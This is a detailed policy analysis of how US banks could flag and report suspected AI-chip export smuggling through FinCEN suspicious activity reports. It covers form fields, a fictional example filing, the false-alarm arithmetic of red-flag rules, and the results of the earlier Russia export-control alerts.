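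The timing is more encouraging. ALX's $1 million payment, the $20 million Thai deposit and the start of Earthmade's Malaysian payments all date from January 2024, two months after FinCEN and BIS had asked banks to watch for AI chips. Charges were announced about 19, 26 and 33 months later, respectively. A bank that had acted on the global notice could have alerted investigators long before then, if they did not already know.

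### Hindsight, selection and the missing control group

The red flags are much easier to see after an indictment. Readers now know that Janford Realtor allegedly smuggled chips, but its bank saw one of many companies with money from abroad. The flags are also not fully independent of the cases. BIS published its chip guidance in May 2025, before prosecutors announced any of the American cases in the table, but its agents were already investigating Megaspeed and had stopped a Hao Global shipment. BIS may have written some of the flags with these schemes in mind.

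A fair test would also apply the flags to lawful companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5,000 American companies resell AI hardware and 20 of them smuggle it. A flag that fits 80% of the smugglers and 5% of the others would pick out 16 smugglers and 249 lawful companies, so about 6% of the companies it flagged would be smugglers. If a second, equally accurate flag were independent of the first, requiring both would pick out about 13 smugglers and 12 lawful companies. Real flags overlap, so the gain would be smaller. For example, a lawful AI startup is likely to be both young and spending other people's money.

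Banks could measure how often honest companies match a draft flag by running it over the past accounts of known, lawful hardware buyers. FinCEN could ask a few large banks to do this before it issues an alert. This would be more informative than testing the flags on another prosecution, because prosecuted cases can show only how often smugglers match a flag.

The cases also overrepresent smugglers who work or bank in the United States, where American prosecutors can most easily make arrests and subpoena records. Smugglers who buy abroad, pay through foreign banks and stay out of the country will appear less often. Careless smugglers are probably overrepresented too, and the flags may fit them better than competent ones.

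None of the announcements appears to credit a bank report. An FBI official thanked "private sector" partners in the Justice Department's statement on Earthmade, but that could mean a bank, a server maker or a freight company. Any clues in the announcements about how suspicion arose point mostly to Commerce investigators and manufacturers' compliance staff. Prosecutors can demand account records once they have opened a case, so the detailed payment figures do not show that a bank alerted the authorities.

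The law keeps SARs secret, so a press release would probably not mention one even if it had started the investigation. The lack of any mention is therefore only weak evidence that banks filed none. FinCEN and BIS can check by searching for each defendant's name among the SARs filed before the investigation began. They could publish the total without identifying any bank or case, and it would show whether banks had missed these companies or had reported them to no effect.

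## The key term and the filing instructions

The Texas bank has to put its three reasons for suspicion into a report that an export investigator can find among the roughly 13,000 SARs that financial firms file every day. The key term makes that search possible and lets FinCEN count the reports on a subject, add up the money involved and publish the patterns. According to JD Supra, FinCEN's September 2023 study of Russian procurement drew on reports that banks filed in response to the joint alerts.

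An unusual key term such as FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS works better than an ordinary phrase because nobody would write it by accident. In its 2012 list, FinCEN asked filers to write phrases such as "tax refund fraud", which many filers would write without having read an advisory. However, a bank that has never heard of the alert may still report a smuggler, and an analyst who searches only for the key term will miss that report.

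### The form, field by field

**Field 2** is a short note to FinCEN, limited to 50 characters in the current filing instructions (FinCEN, 2026). A filer who suspects evasion on behalf of Russia or Belarus writes FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS both here and in the narrative, the free-text account at the end of the form. The term for the rest of the world, FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT, goes in the same two places. *Filing Institution Note to FinCEN in SAR Form* (BankersOnline, 2021), a page for bank staff, advises fitting as many terms as possible into field 2 and listing all of them in the narrative.

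Field 38 has 19 boxes for activities such as bribery and identity theft, but none for export-control evasion. In their 2023 global notice, FinCEN and BIS asked filers to tick 38(z), "other", and write "Export Evasion". This gives analysts a second phrase to search for if the filer forgets the key term. Filers should tick any other boxes that apply, such as 37(c) for questionable documents or 36(k) for a suspicious third party in the payment.

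**Field 45** is meant for financial products such as mortgages and debit cards. The agencies use its "other" line, 45(z), for the industry code of the smuggled goods. Servers would go under 334111, computer manufacturing, which also covers laptops, so the code alone is of little use for identifying AI hardware. It is more useful when combined with field 10a, where the filer enters the code for the suspect's business. An analyst could search for reports with estate agents in 10a and computers in 45(z), which might have found Janford Realtor if its bank had filed a report.

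**Field 46** records how the customer paid. It has a box for funds transfers, while a letter of credit has to go under "other".

The agencies did not mention **field 48**, which takes up to 99 descriptions of products or payment instruments. It would be a good place for "AI server", a model name or an HS code. Field 47 is for commodities, but FinCEN seems to have meant goods like oil or grain, because field 49 is for the market where the commodity trades.

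The agencies want the narrative to include everything the bank knows about the goods, accounts, locations, owners, transport companies and other banks involved. They also ask for the available shipping and trade-finance documents, but the form accepts only one attachment, a spreadsheet file of up to one megabyte, so the bank can't send the packing list itself. It has to copy the important details into the narrative, say which documents it holds and keep them for five years. FinCEN and law enforcement can then request them. The agencies warn banks to check that whoever asks is an official.

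### Tips, cash reports and joint SARs

The usual 30 days for filing a SAR may be too long if the servers are leaving the country next week. FinCEN requires banks to call law enforcement at once about violations that need immediate attention, and gives ongoing money laundering as an example. An imminent export like this arguably qualifies too. FinCEN's hotline is for suspected terrorist activity, so the bank should call the BIS enforcement hotline.

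BIS also takes tips by email and through a confidential web form. A tip does not replace the SAR, but the bank can record in fields 89 to 92 whom it contacted and when. The bank's legal protection for filing SARs should also cover a tip to BIS. Distributors and chip makers do not file SARs but can send tips, which FinCEN's count of SARs will not include.

The agencies also give instructions for Form 8300, which businesses use to report cash payments of more than $10,000. They ask the filer to tick box 1b, for a suspicious transaction, and write the key term in the comments. A business can use the form voluntarily for a smaller suspicious payment. This is the only FinCEN form in the instructions that a server distributor might have to file, but it will rarely matter because very few buyers pay for AI servers in cash.

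Two or more institutions can file a joint SAR. This could help banks report chip smuggling when the front company and the distributor have different American banks, because each bank sees only part of the deal. But every joint filer must approve the whole report, and a bank that names another as a joint filer without its approval may be wilfully violating the BSA. FinCEN also bars joint reports if a suspect is a director, employee or owner of one of the banks. Two separate SARs that name the same companies would probably be nearly as useful.

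### Where the two terms meet

If the filer suspects export-control evasion but is unsure whether it is connected to Russia, the agencies suggest using both terms. A bank might do this when a Hong Kong company with customers in China and Russia buys AI servers. With a space between them, the two terms take up 40 of the 50 characters in field 2.

A report on a suspected sale of AI servers to China needs only the global term, but if a front company is buying drone parts for Iran, the filer could reasonably also include IRAN-2025-A002, which FinCEN introduced in June 2025 for Iranian oil smuggling and weapons procurement.

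Field 2 has confused filers since it was introduced. One BankersOnline user asked whether FinCEN wanted filers to cite every advisory or only "current" ones, and what "current" meant. The user also asked whether to cite the advisory on elder financial exploitation, since the form already had a box for that.

### A term for AI hardware

FinCEN could keep using the global term for AI chips, add a sub-term to it, or issue a new alert with a separate term.

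Keeping the global term would be the least work for banks. Analysts would have to find the chip cases by searching the reports for words such as "GPU" and "H200". Suppose, with invented numbers, that banks file 2,000 reports a year under the global term, of which 100 concern AI servers and 70 of those name the goods in recognisable words. A text search would find the 70, along with some reports on gaming cards. One analyst spending ten minutes on each report could read all 2,000 in about eight weeks, and a language model could sort them much faster. So unless the volume is far higher, analysts do not need a new term just to find the reports.

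The other 30 reports are a harder problem, because a bank that did not know the goods were AI servers would not have used a chip term either. FinCEN could ask banks to use the term for any suspicious payment to a server maker or distributor, but then it would also collect reports about laptops.

Measurement is a better reason for a new term. Officials need a label that filers use consistently to tell whether banks are reporting more suspected chip smuggling than last year. Text searches are less reliable because product names change every year. A rising count would be a poor measure of smuggling itself, since it could mean only that more banks had read the alert.

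A separate term would also draw more attention to the subject, but it would compete with many others. FinCEN's list of key terms, last updated in July 2026, has nearly 90 entries, the oldest from 2009. FinCEN added nine in 2023, nine in 2024, eight in 2025 and seven by late July 2026. Some of these entries reuse older terms, as the 2023 supplemental alert did with FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS.

FinCEN rarely rescinds a key term. Its term for violence by Israeli settlers in the West Bank lasted just under a year, from February 2024 until nine days after President Trump took office. A term for abuse of passports from St Kitts and Nevis lasted almost twelve years. Chip policy also changes with administrations, so a separate chip term could be short-lived. If FinCEN rescinded it, the old reports would still exist, but banks would stop filing new ones under that term.

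Mislabelling would be a problem from the start. Some banks would keep using the global term for chips, others would switch to the new term, and a few would use it for any shipment of electronics. Reports under the global term might fall even if banks were reporting as much evasion as before.

Bank examiners are unlikely to correct technical mistakes like a wrong key term. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed giving banks more freedom to concentrate on higher-risk activity. The Federal Reserve made a similar proposal in July, under which its supervisors would focus on "significant or systemic" failures instead of technical ones, according to Morrison Foerster.

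A sub-term avoids most of these problems. FinCEN used a similar system during the pandemic, with COVID19 as the general term and narrower ones such as COVID19 MM, for impostor scams and money mules (people who move stolen money for others). That system may have become too complicated. The full term for unemployment insurance fraud, with its advisory number, fills all 50 characters of field 2, and in February 2021 FinCEN had to issue a consolidated guide to its COVID terms.

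One short sub-term would be enough for chips. A filer could write "FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT AICHIPS", which takes 29 characters and leaves room for the Russian term. A new stand-alone term such as FIN-2027-AICHIPS would not fit in field 2 alongside both existing terms. The global term would stay on every report, so its count would remain comparable with earlier years, and analysts could still find a report if the filer forgot the sub-term.

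FinCEN should probably issue a new alert that keeps the global term and adds this sub-term. The alert would describe how chip smugglers work, which the 2023 global notice does not, and banks would have to learn only one new term. FinCEN should also ask for the product name in field 48, so that analysts can separate accelerators from gaming cards that a filer has labelled AICHIPS.

### A model filing

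The example filing below covers the Malaysian order for 64 servers, and its companies and events are fictional. It uses only the key term that exists today. If FinCEN adopted the sub-term, the filer would add AICHIPS in field 2 and in the narrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Type of filing | Initial report |
| 2. Note to FinCEN | FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT |
| 4. Subjects | Example Compute Sdn Bhd (Malaysia); Sample Trading Ltd (Hong Kong) |
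| 10a. Buyer's industry code | 518210 (data centres) |
| 29. Amount | $5,760,000 |
| 30. Date of activity | 11/23/2026 |
| 36(k). Third-party transactor | Ticked |
| 37(c). Questionable documentation | Ticked |
| 38(z). Other suspicious activity | Export Evasion |
| 45(z). Other product type | 334111 |
| 46(c). Funds transfer | Ticked |
| 48. Product description | 64 servers with Nvidia H200 GPUs, HS 8471.50 |
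| 89 and 92. Law enforcement contact | BIS, 12/02/2026 |

Narrative:

> FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT. On 11/23/2026 our customer Model Servers LLC, Texas, received a $5,760,000 wire from Sample Trading Ltd, Hong Kong. It is a 30% deposit on 64 servers, each with eight Nvidia H200 accelerators, at $300,000 per server. The buyer is Example Compute Sdn Bhd, Kuala Lumpur, which registered in June 2026. We found no link between buyer and payer. The installation address on the end-user certification is a freight company's warehouse in Port Klang. Model Servers has not produced a BIS licence or named an exception. It plans to ship by air from Dallas on 12/15/2026 through Placeholder Freight Inc., after the buyer pays the remaining $13,440,000. We hold the order, invoice, certification and wire record. We called BIS on 12/02/2026.

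A bank that mostly reports money laundering might describe the wire in detail and leave out the shipment. BIS probably needs the shipping date and the forwarder's name most urgently, because its agents may still be able to stop the crates in Dallas. The chip model and the missing licence help the agents decide whether they have grounds to stop them.

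## How a bank turns an alert into reports

Someone at the Texas bank has to notice the $5.76 million deposit before anyone can fill in the form. Bank staff cannot review every payment, so what they notice depends mostly on choices the bank made when the alert came out.

### From the alert to the decision to file

A bank first decides whether the alert is relevant to its business. Every US bank must have a compliance programme, and OCC, FDIC and NCUA's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), a proposal by three bank regulators, lists the four traditional parts: internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit. A farm lender can reasonably keep the alert on file and do nothing more. A bank whose customers include computer wholesalers and freight forwarders should count them, raise the risk rating of those that send AI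 servers abroad, and work out which of the alert's red flags it can use.

When a company applies for an account, the bank asks what it does, who owns it, where it trades and how much money it expects to move. If a reseller forecasts sales of $200,000 a month, a $5 million month will stand out against that baseline.

FinCEN proposed changes to these customer checks in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026), the rule would explicitly allow banks to ask for more information about a company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. That would help a bank identify who is behind a new server trader, although the headquarters test for chips depends on the parent company, not on individuals. FinCEN would also make permanent an exemption that lets banks skip identifying the owners again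 when a customer opens another account. This might mean fewer questions for a smuggler who buys a dormant company with an existing account.

Once the account is open, software screens its payments. The bank has to turn red flags into rules that the software can apply. "A new company buys AI servers" might become a rule that flags any payment over $1 million from a company registered less than a year ago to a payee on a list of server sellers. Some red flags, such as a customer dodging questions, don't appear in payment data, so the bank also has to train the employees who talk to customers to spot them.

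Each payment that meets a rule produces a hit, which an analyst reviews. Most hits have an obvious innocent explanation, and the analyst closes them with a short note. For the others, the analyst searches company registries, reviews the account's past transactions and may ask the customer for more information, such as where the money came from. Hayes, a lawyer at Steptoe, advised exporters in 2023 to have compliance programmes that would let them answer such requests. An honest distributor might mention the bank's questions to a dishonest buyer, so the bank should ask only for documents it would want for any large foreign order.

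A senior compliance officer or a committee then decides whether to file. Banks generally start the 30-day clock when a review finds a reason for suspicion, not when the software flags the transaction, and a backlog can delay that review by weeks. In the model filing, the call to BIS comes nine days after the deposit, which would be fast. If the distributor ships on the day it receives full payment, the servers may be gone before an analyst opens the case.

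### What each bank in the deal sees

When BIS published guidance for banks in October 2024, it said, "Every export – every single one – has a related financial transaction", as quoted by the law firm MassPoint. However, a bank can learn very little about the export from most of these transactions. Banking bodies usually estimate that about 80% of world trade runs on open account, where the bank sees only a wire with no shipping papers. The share for AI servers may differ, since sellers of scarce hardware can demand payment in advance, but an advance payment looks much the same to the bank.

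What a bank can find out depends on its role:

| Role | Company it knows | What it normally sees | Best way to learn more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporter's bank, handling wires | Distributor | Payer, amount, date, memo | Ask the distributor for the order and end-user certification |
| Lender to the exporter | Distributor, in detail | Unpaid invoices by customer, stock, large contracts | Check new foreign customers that owe large sums |
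| Issuer of a letter of credit | Buyer | Application, invoice, packing list, transport papers | Compare the goods with the buyer's business and premises |
| Correspondent bank | Neither | Names, addresses, amount, memo | Ask the foreign bank that sent the payment |

A bank that lends a distributor money against its unpaid invoices wants to know whether the customers will pay, so it already has a commercial reason to ask about a five-month-old company in Kuala Lumpur that owes $13 million. A bank that lends to a data centre and takes the servers as collateral has a stronger reason to ask questions, because it could not easily recover the servers from China. It may record their serial numbers and send someone to check that they are still there. Smugglers would probably avoid such a loan and pay with the real buyer's money.

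The bank that issues a letter of credit sees the most about an individual order. It should ask about the end user before issuing the credit, because it owes the money once the seller presents documents that match the terms, and the International Chamber of Commerce's usual rules give it only five banking days to examine them. When a foreign front company places the order, the issuing bank is normally abroad.

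The correspondent bank has the least information, and the law does not require much more to accompany the payment. According to American Banker's *Fed, Fincen look to require banks to hold more data on transfers*, the BSA's recordkeeping rule requires the sender's bank to keep the sender's name and address, the amount and date, any payment instructions and the name of the recipient's bank, a list that does not include the goods being paid for.

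In 2020, the Federal Reserve and FinCEN proposed lowering this rule's threshold for cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250. FinCEN proposed the same threshold for the "travel rule", under which banks pass information about a transfer to one another. The agencies argued that terrorists and drug traffickers were using small transfers, and they did not expect the change to increase the burden on banks. Banks disagreed, and the American Bankers Association asked the agencies to consider the cost and whether the records would help law enforcement, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA Urges Withdrawal of Proposed Rule Lowering Reporting Threshold for Funds Transfers* (2020). The association also complained that the agencies were relying on public comments from 2006.

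The agencies withdrew the plan on 9 November 2026. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reports that they had received nearly 3,000 comments and cited the years that had passed since the proposal and changes in cryptocurrency markets and law.

The lower threshold would have made almost no difference for AI servers, since a single server costs about a hundred times the existing threshold. The agencies also dropped wording that would have explicitly brought some digital currencies under the rules. That omission could matter more if smugglers start to pay in cryptocurrency. Requiring a short description of the goods in large trade payments would help with chips, but neither agency has proposed such a rule, and bankers would presumably object to it on the same grounds.

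### General Prohibition Ten

Under the BSA, a bank can report a suspicious payment and still process it. But General Prohibition Ten of the EAR forbids anyone to finance or service an item subject to those regulations if they know that a violation involving it has occurred, is about to occur or is intended.

BIS explained how this applies to banks in *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (2024). The guidance appears to be the first formal indication that BIS could act against banks for their own violations of export rules, according to Paul, Weiss' *Commerce's BIS Issues Guidance to Financial Institutions on Export Control Compliance*. *BIS Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions, Highlighting Compliance Considerations for Non-Exporters* (Mortlock, Mosman et al., 2024) notes that BIS added no new legal requirement but implicitly raised the standard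 it expects of banks.

"Knowledge" here includes awareness that a violation is highly probable, and BIS can infer it if a bank ignores facts or deliberately avoids learning them. The prohibition applies to banks worldwide. A bank in Malaysia that holds a front company's account doesn't have to report to FinCEN, but it can still violate the EAR by moving the money. BIS might struggle to punish a bank with no American business, though any bank that needs dollar payments has reason to be careful.

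BIS recommends different checks at different times:

| When | Check | If the bank finds something |
|---|---|---|
| Before opening an account, and regularly afterwards | Compare customers, and sometimes their customers, with BIS's restricted-party lists and with lists of companies that have shipped high-priority goods to Russia | Give it heavy weight in the customer's risk rating. If the customer exports, ask it to certify that it has adequate controls |
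| Before a cross-border payment that probably involves an export | Compare the names and addresses in the payment with certain lists of the highest-risk parties | Hold the payment until the bank establishes that the export is lawful |
| After payments | Review them for red flags | Investigate, and if a serious flag remains unresolved, refuse further transactions with those parties |

Before a payment, the bank checks only names and addresses. BIS does not expect it to stop a wire because the buyer is new, or to request extra names just to screen them. The high-risk lists include people BIS has barred from exporting, certain military-intelligence bodies, and part of the Entity List. That part covers companies marked "footnote 4", which BIS uses for firms linked to advanced computing and supercomputers, most of them Chinese. Banks that follow the guidance therefore already screen for some of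 the most likely buyers of smuggled accelerators, at least when those firms buy in their own names.

The comparison with companies that have shipped goods to Russia would be hard to copy for chips, because a similar list for China would be mostly lawful traders.

For the reviews after payment, BIS singled out four red flags that can amount to "knowledge" by themselves:

- The customer refuses to give details about end users, end uses or ownership.
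- A party's name matches or resembles one on a restricted-party list.
- A party shares premises with a company on the Entity List or the Treasury's main sanctions list, or uses an address that BIS considers high-risk.
- A payment due from a country of concern comes through a different country or company at the last minute.

None of the four flags appears clearly in the published facts of the seven chip cases. A chip alert would need strong flags of its own. The best candidate is a large payment from an unrelated company, when neither the buyer nor the distributor can explain it.

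A bank can resolve a flag by confirming that the goods do not need a licence or already have one. BIS does not confirm licences to third parties, so the bank should ask its customer for a copy. If the application is pending, the bank can use the application number to track it in a BIS online system. Otherwise, BIS says banks can generally rely on what their customers tell them, unless they have reason to think it false. This standard is lenient for AI servers, because several of the prosecuted schemes allegedly depended on false assurances.

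Filing a SAR also makes it harder for the bank to claim ignorance. If the Texas bank sends the model filing and then accepts the remaining $13.44 million, it could hardly claim not to know of a high probability of a violation. The sensible course for the bank is to file the report and refuse the balance until it sees a licence.

In money-laundering cases, investigators sometimes ask a bank to keep an account open so that they can watch it. BIS says it does not generally authorise transactions that General Prohibition Ten would forbid, so a bank that gets such a request in a chip case should ask BIS for its position in writing. BIS may also respond to a SAR by giving the bank information that establishes knowledge of unlawful exports. It then expects the bank to stop servicing those exports, if necessary by dropping the customer.

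### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a large bank handles 100,000 payments for electronics in a year and 100 of them pay for diverted goods. A red flag fits 60% of the diverted payments and 5% of the lawful ones. These numbers are invented, and the share of diverted payments at a typical bank may well be lower than one in a thousand.

A single flag produces 5,055 hits, of which 60 are real. If the bank requires two flags, and the flags are independent of each other, 60% of the 60 remain, along with 5% of the 4,995 lawful payments. The table continues the calculation:

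| Rule | Diverted payments found | Lawful payments flagged | Total hits | Share of hits that are real | Diverted payments missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 60 | 4,995 | 5,055 | 1.2% | 40 |
| Two flags | 36 | 250 | 286 | 13% | 64 |
| Three flags | 22 | 12 | 34 | 63% | 78 |
| Any two of three flags | 65 | 724 | 789 | 8% | 35 |

If an analyst spends half an hour on each hit, requiring only one flag creates about 2,500 hours of review, more than a year's work for one person. Requiring three flags cuts that to 17 hours, but the bank misses 78 of the 100 diverted payments. The best rule depends on how much the bank and the authorities mind a missed shipment compared with a wasted hour.

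The last row is the most useful for someone drafting an alert. When the bank looks for payments that match any two of three flags, it finds more diverted payments than with one flag, and its analysts have less than a sixth as many hits to review. An alert could therefore tell banks to look for a combination of flags from a short list, instead of leaving them to decide how much weight each flag deserves.

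In practice, though, flags overlap. Suppose that 40% of the lawful payments that meet the first flag also meet the second, instead of 5%, and that 80% of the diverted payments that meet the first also meet the second. Requiring both flags then produces 2,046 hits, of which 48 are diverted payments. The bank finds 12 more diverted payments than with independent flags, but must review seven times as many hits.

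Red flags overlap less if they draw on different kinds of information. How long the buyer has been in business, where its money comes from and where the goods are delivered are a better set than several facts about its website. A smuggler can still avoid all three flags by using an established company with its own data centre. The buyer in the Super Micro case allegedly pretended to have its own data centre.

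Payment size may help more than another flag. AI servers are so expensive that most diverted orders involve large sums, while most electronics payments are probably small. If 2,000 of the 100,000 payments exceeded $1 million, and 90 of the 100 diverted ones were among them, applying a single flag only to the large payments would produce about 150 hits, 54 of them diverted payments. That share, 36%, is far higher than with two flags applied to all payments, and the bank would also find more of the diverted payments. Smugglers could keep each payment under $1 million, but a $19 million order would then need at least 20 payments, and the bank could add up what each payer sends in a month. For Russia, where many of the components were cheap, a size limit would have missed much of the trade.

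### Why banks report too much or close accounts

A bank that files an unnecessary SAR loses a few hours of staff time, but it may face a penalty if it fails to file a necessary one. In August 2026, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations of the BSA, its largest such penalty against a broker-dealer, according to Morrison Foerster. Banks therefore tend to file when in doubt, a habit known as defensive filing. Analysts at FinCEN and BIS then have to find the useful reports among the rest.

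A new alert adds to the problem, because banks can no longer claim they didn't know about the flags in it. After an alert on chips, banks would probably file many reports about ordinary computer resellers. FinCEN could reduce the number by publishing examples of combinations of facts that do not call for a report, such as a new AI company that buys servers with money from a known investor and installs them in a known data centre.

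The other defensive response is to close the account. If a small exporter's account earns the bank $5,000 a year and each review costs $1,000, five false alarms use up all the income. The bank may then decide to refuse all small companies that sell servers to Malaysia. In their alerts, FinCEN and BIS warn against dropping whole classes of customers. Lawful resellers would lose their accounts, while smugglers could move to a bank that checks customers less closely. Investigators would also lose payment records they might have used to trace the real buyer.

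General Prohibition Ten makes this warning harder to follow. When a serious flag remains unresolved, BIS tells banks to refuse further business with the parties involved. It does not tell them to refuse similar companies, but a bank that has had trouble with two server exporters may turn away a third without investigating it.

Banks reasonably object that exporters know what the goods are and who ordered them, while banks mostly do not. BIS acknowledges this in its guidance as a reason not to expect a full review of every payment before it goes through. It still wants banks to review payments afterwards, and they may not claim ignorance if they chose not to.

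### The 2026 proposals on supervision

Regulators are trying to reduce defensive filing by changing what they punish. FinCEN and three bank regulators proposed new rules for compliance programmes in April 2026, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. Once a bank has properly established its programme, FinCEN would generally take action only over a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out, according to *Old Wine New Bottles* (2026) on the legal blog Subject to Inquiry. McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program* says the protection would not cover a bank that had failed to set up a programme.

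The change may be smaller than it sounds. According to Subject to Inquiry, FinCEN's director said in 2014 that the agency brought civil cases over "pervasive and systemic, or egregious, failures". But a bank's usual examiners work for other agencies, and they can criticise its programme without a public case. FinCEN also wants those agencies to notify and consult it before taking significant action over a bank's programme, which might make their approach more consistent.

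Morrison Foerster still described the rules as proposals on 26 October, and the agencies do not appear to have adopted them since. A bank that reads a chip alert in December 2026 therefore has to plan for the existing rules.

If the agencies adopt the proposals, a bank that missed one smuggler despite a sound programme would have less to fear, and so less reason to report every server reseller. But it could also decide to do very little about chips, because banks would have to build FinCEN's national priorities into their risk assessments and direct resources to their higher-risk customers. FinCEN's 2021 list of priorities includes the financing of weapons of mass destruction but does not mention AI chips. Drafters should therefore state in the alert which priority covers chip diversion and which kinds of bank are most exposed to it. Otherwise, many compliance officers will reasonably spend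 their time on fraud and drug money.

The proposals would also leave General Prohibition Ten unchanged. BIS enforces the EAR separately, and a bank can violate the prohibition with a single payment, however good its compliance programme is.

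## What reporting the alerts produced

Banks and other financial firms used the Russian key term in 333 reports during its first year or so. BIS used some of the reports to open investigations and blacklist companies, but the share it could use shrank as more came in. It is much harder to establish whether the reports and BIS's actions left Russia with fewer chips.

### The first 333 reports

FinCEN's *Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data*, published in September 2023, analysed the reports. FinCEN searched for FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS in reports filed between 28 June 2022, the day of the first alert, and 12 July 2023, and found 333, or about 27 a month. Depository institutions, mainly banks, filed 96% of them, and holding companies and financial technology firms filed most of the rest.

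The reports described almost $1 billion in suspicious activity, or about $3 million each. FinCEN gave no median, so a few very large reports may account for much of the total. Filers named 1,795 subjects, between five and six per report, which suggests that they were often describing networks and not single payments. FinCEN listed the ten places where subjects most often had an address:

| Place | Subjects |
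|---|---|
| United States | 976 |
| Russia | 322 |
| China | 130 |
| Hong Kong | 126 |
| Turkey | 49 |
| United Arab Emirates | 43 |
| United Kingdom | 33 |
| Canada | 30 |
| Singapore | 30 |
| Cyprus | 17 |

More than half of the subjects had American addresses. Many were presumably suppliers, and some may not have known where their goods ended up.

The foreign addresses only partly match the 18 transshipment points that FinCEN and BIS had named in the 2022 alert. The United Kingdom, Canada and Cyprus were not among the 18. No country in Central Asia or the Caucasus reached the top ten, although earlier trade data had pointed to Armenia, Georgia and Kazakhstan, as Global Trade Review's *Banks report US$1bn of suspected Russian export control evasion* notes. One likely reason is that goods and money take different routes. If a trader ships capacitors through Kazakhstan but pays for them from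 an account in Hong Kong, an American bank sees only the Hong Kong account. The country list in a chip alert should therefore draw on payment records as well as customs records.

Most of the companies that filers linked to possible evasion were in electronics. They made or sold products such as microelectronic components, imaging technology and electronic filters. A smaller group dealt in industrial machinery, such as gas compressors and welding equipment.

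FinCEN described several of the reports without naming anyone. In one, an American maker of fluid transfer components received wire transfers from Russia between December 2021 and October 2022. A company in Central Asia then began paying it instead, a change the bank could see without knowing what the components were.

Another report concerned an American underwater technology company that returned money to a Russian "ecological center" in the spring of 2022. The money had come from the Hong Kong subsidiary of a Chinese company that BIS had put on the Entity List for acquiring American goods to help Russia monitor submarines. To make this connection, the filer had to find out who owned the payer.

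Other reports were vaguer. One filer noticed that an electronics retailer in the United Arab Emirates dealt with companies in Azerbaijan, Estonia, Serbia and elsewhere that had nothing obvious in common. The filer suspected that the retailer was buying for Russian customers but could not say what the payments were for.

In most cases the transaction details did not specify the item, and the filer worked out the company's industry from its account records or from research. Knowing the industry was often enough for Russia, but a report that an unnamed "electronics company" had sold something to Malaysia would be much less useful to BIS.

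### Why the billion-dollar total is soft

The total of almost $1 billion is not an estimate of the value of smuggled goods. It can include attempted payments that were never completed. It also includes amended reports and follow-up reports on continuing activity, so the same money may appear more than once.

Some of the transactions dated back to April 2016, almost six years before the full-scale invasion. At that time, exporters could still lawfully send many of these goods to Russia. A bank that becomes suspicious of a customer often reviews the whole account and reports everything that looks related. This helps investigators, but it inflates any total for evasion since 2022.

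Anthony Rapa, a trade lawyer at Blank Rome, told Global Trade Review that the amount seemed high for illicit diversion, but noted that it covered only what banks had detected. The total includes lawful trade and leaves out schemes that no bank noticed, so it could overstate or understate illicit diversion.

Dollar totals would be even less informative for AI chips. The buyer in the Super Micro case allegedly bought $2.5 billion of servers, so one report on that buyer could exceed the Russian total. FinCEN should publish the median dollar amount of chip reports and list the largest few separately.

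### How the count compares with other subjects

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2022, financial firms filed about 11,800 SARs a day, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2022*. The daily average rose to 12,600 in the next fiscal year (FinCEN, *Year in Review for FY 2023*, 2024). At those rates, FinCEN received about 4.7 million SARs over the period of the Russian analysis. About one in 14,000 of them carried the export-control key term.

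FinCEN has also published counts for other subjects. The monthly rates below are calculated from its totals:

| Subject | Period | Reports | Reports a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian export-control evasion | June 2022 to July 2023 | 333 | 27 |
| Russian sanctions evasion | March to September 2022 | 923 | 135 |
| Financial exploitation of the elderly | June to September 2022 | 19,395 | 5,500 |
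| Ransomware | November 2021 to September 2022 | 826 | 77 |
| Environmental crime | November 2021 to September 2022 | 89 | 9 |
| Cryptocurrency investment scams | September 2023 to December 2025 | 33,904 | 1,200 |

The report counts for the export-control and elder-exploitation alerts are a poor measure of how well each alert worked, because they mostly reflect how common each crime is and how easily a bank can spot it. Millions of older people have bank accounts, and a victim or a worried relative often tells the bank about the fraud. When a server is diverted to the wrong country, no victim contacts the bank.

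The scam reports also involved smaller sums on average. FinCEN put the suspected scam activity at about $12.7 billion, or $375,000 per report, an eighth of the average for reports on Russian export controls.

How much a type of firm seems to contribute can also depend on whether one counts reports or dollars. In a recent FinCEN analysis of human smuggling, depository institutions filed only about 3% of the reports, but those reports covered 61% of the dollars, roughly $3 billion, according to *Fincen data shows how banks spot human smuggling* (Pape, 2026).

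Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Banks cited the 2022 alert in 62 reports in its first three months, or about 20 a month. They must then have filed about 29 a month to reach 333 by July 2023. The rate may have risen because Russian evasion increased, because more banks had read the alert, or because compliance departments had finished building it into their software.

### What BIS did with the reports

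Axelrod, then BIS's enforcement chief, said in a January 2024 speech that before the key terms existed, his analysts had to search through "haystacks" of SARs for the few that concerned exports. Washington Trade & Tariff Letter printed the speech in *Axelrod Announces Self Disclosure Updates*.

In May 2023, Axelrod said that BIS had found one in three of the labelled reports directly useful and had acted on them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Recent Export Control Enforcement Actions 'Just the Beginning,' BIS Official Says* (2023). He thought this was far above the usual rate for SARs. Axelrod (2023) gave Congress a lower share that December. He updated the count in two 2024 speeches, *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery* in March and *Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Delivers Remarks* in December.

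| Date | Key term | Reports reviewed | Reports acted on | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Russian | Not given | Not given | One in three |
| December 2023 | Russian | Over 500 | Just under 100 | Nearly 20% |
| March 2024 | Apparently both | Over 700 | Over 100 | About 14% |
| December 2024 | Both | Over 1,400 | Over 160 | About 11% |

The share fell by two thirds in 19 months. Between the two speeches of 2024, BIS reviewed about 700 more reports and acted on about 60 more, or around 9% of the newer reports.

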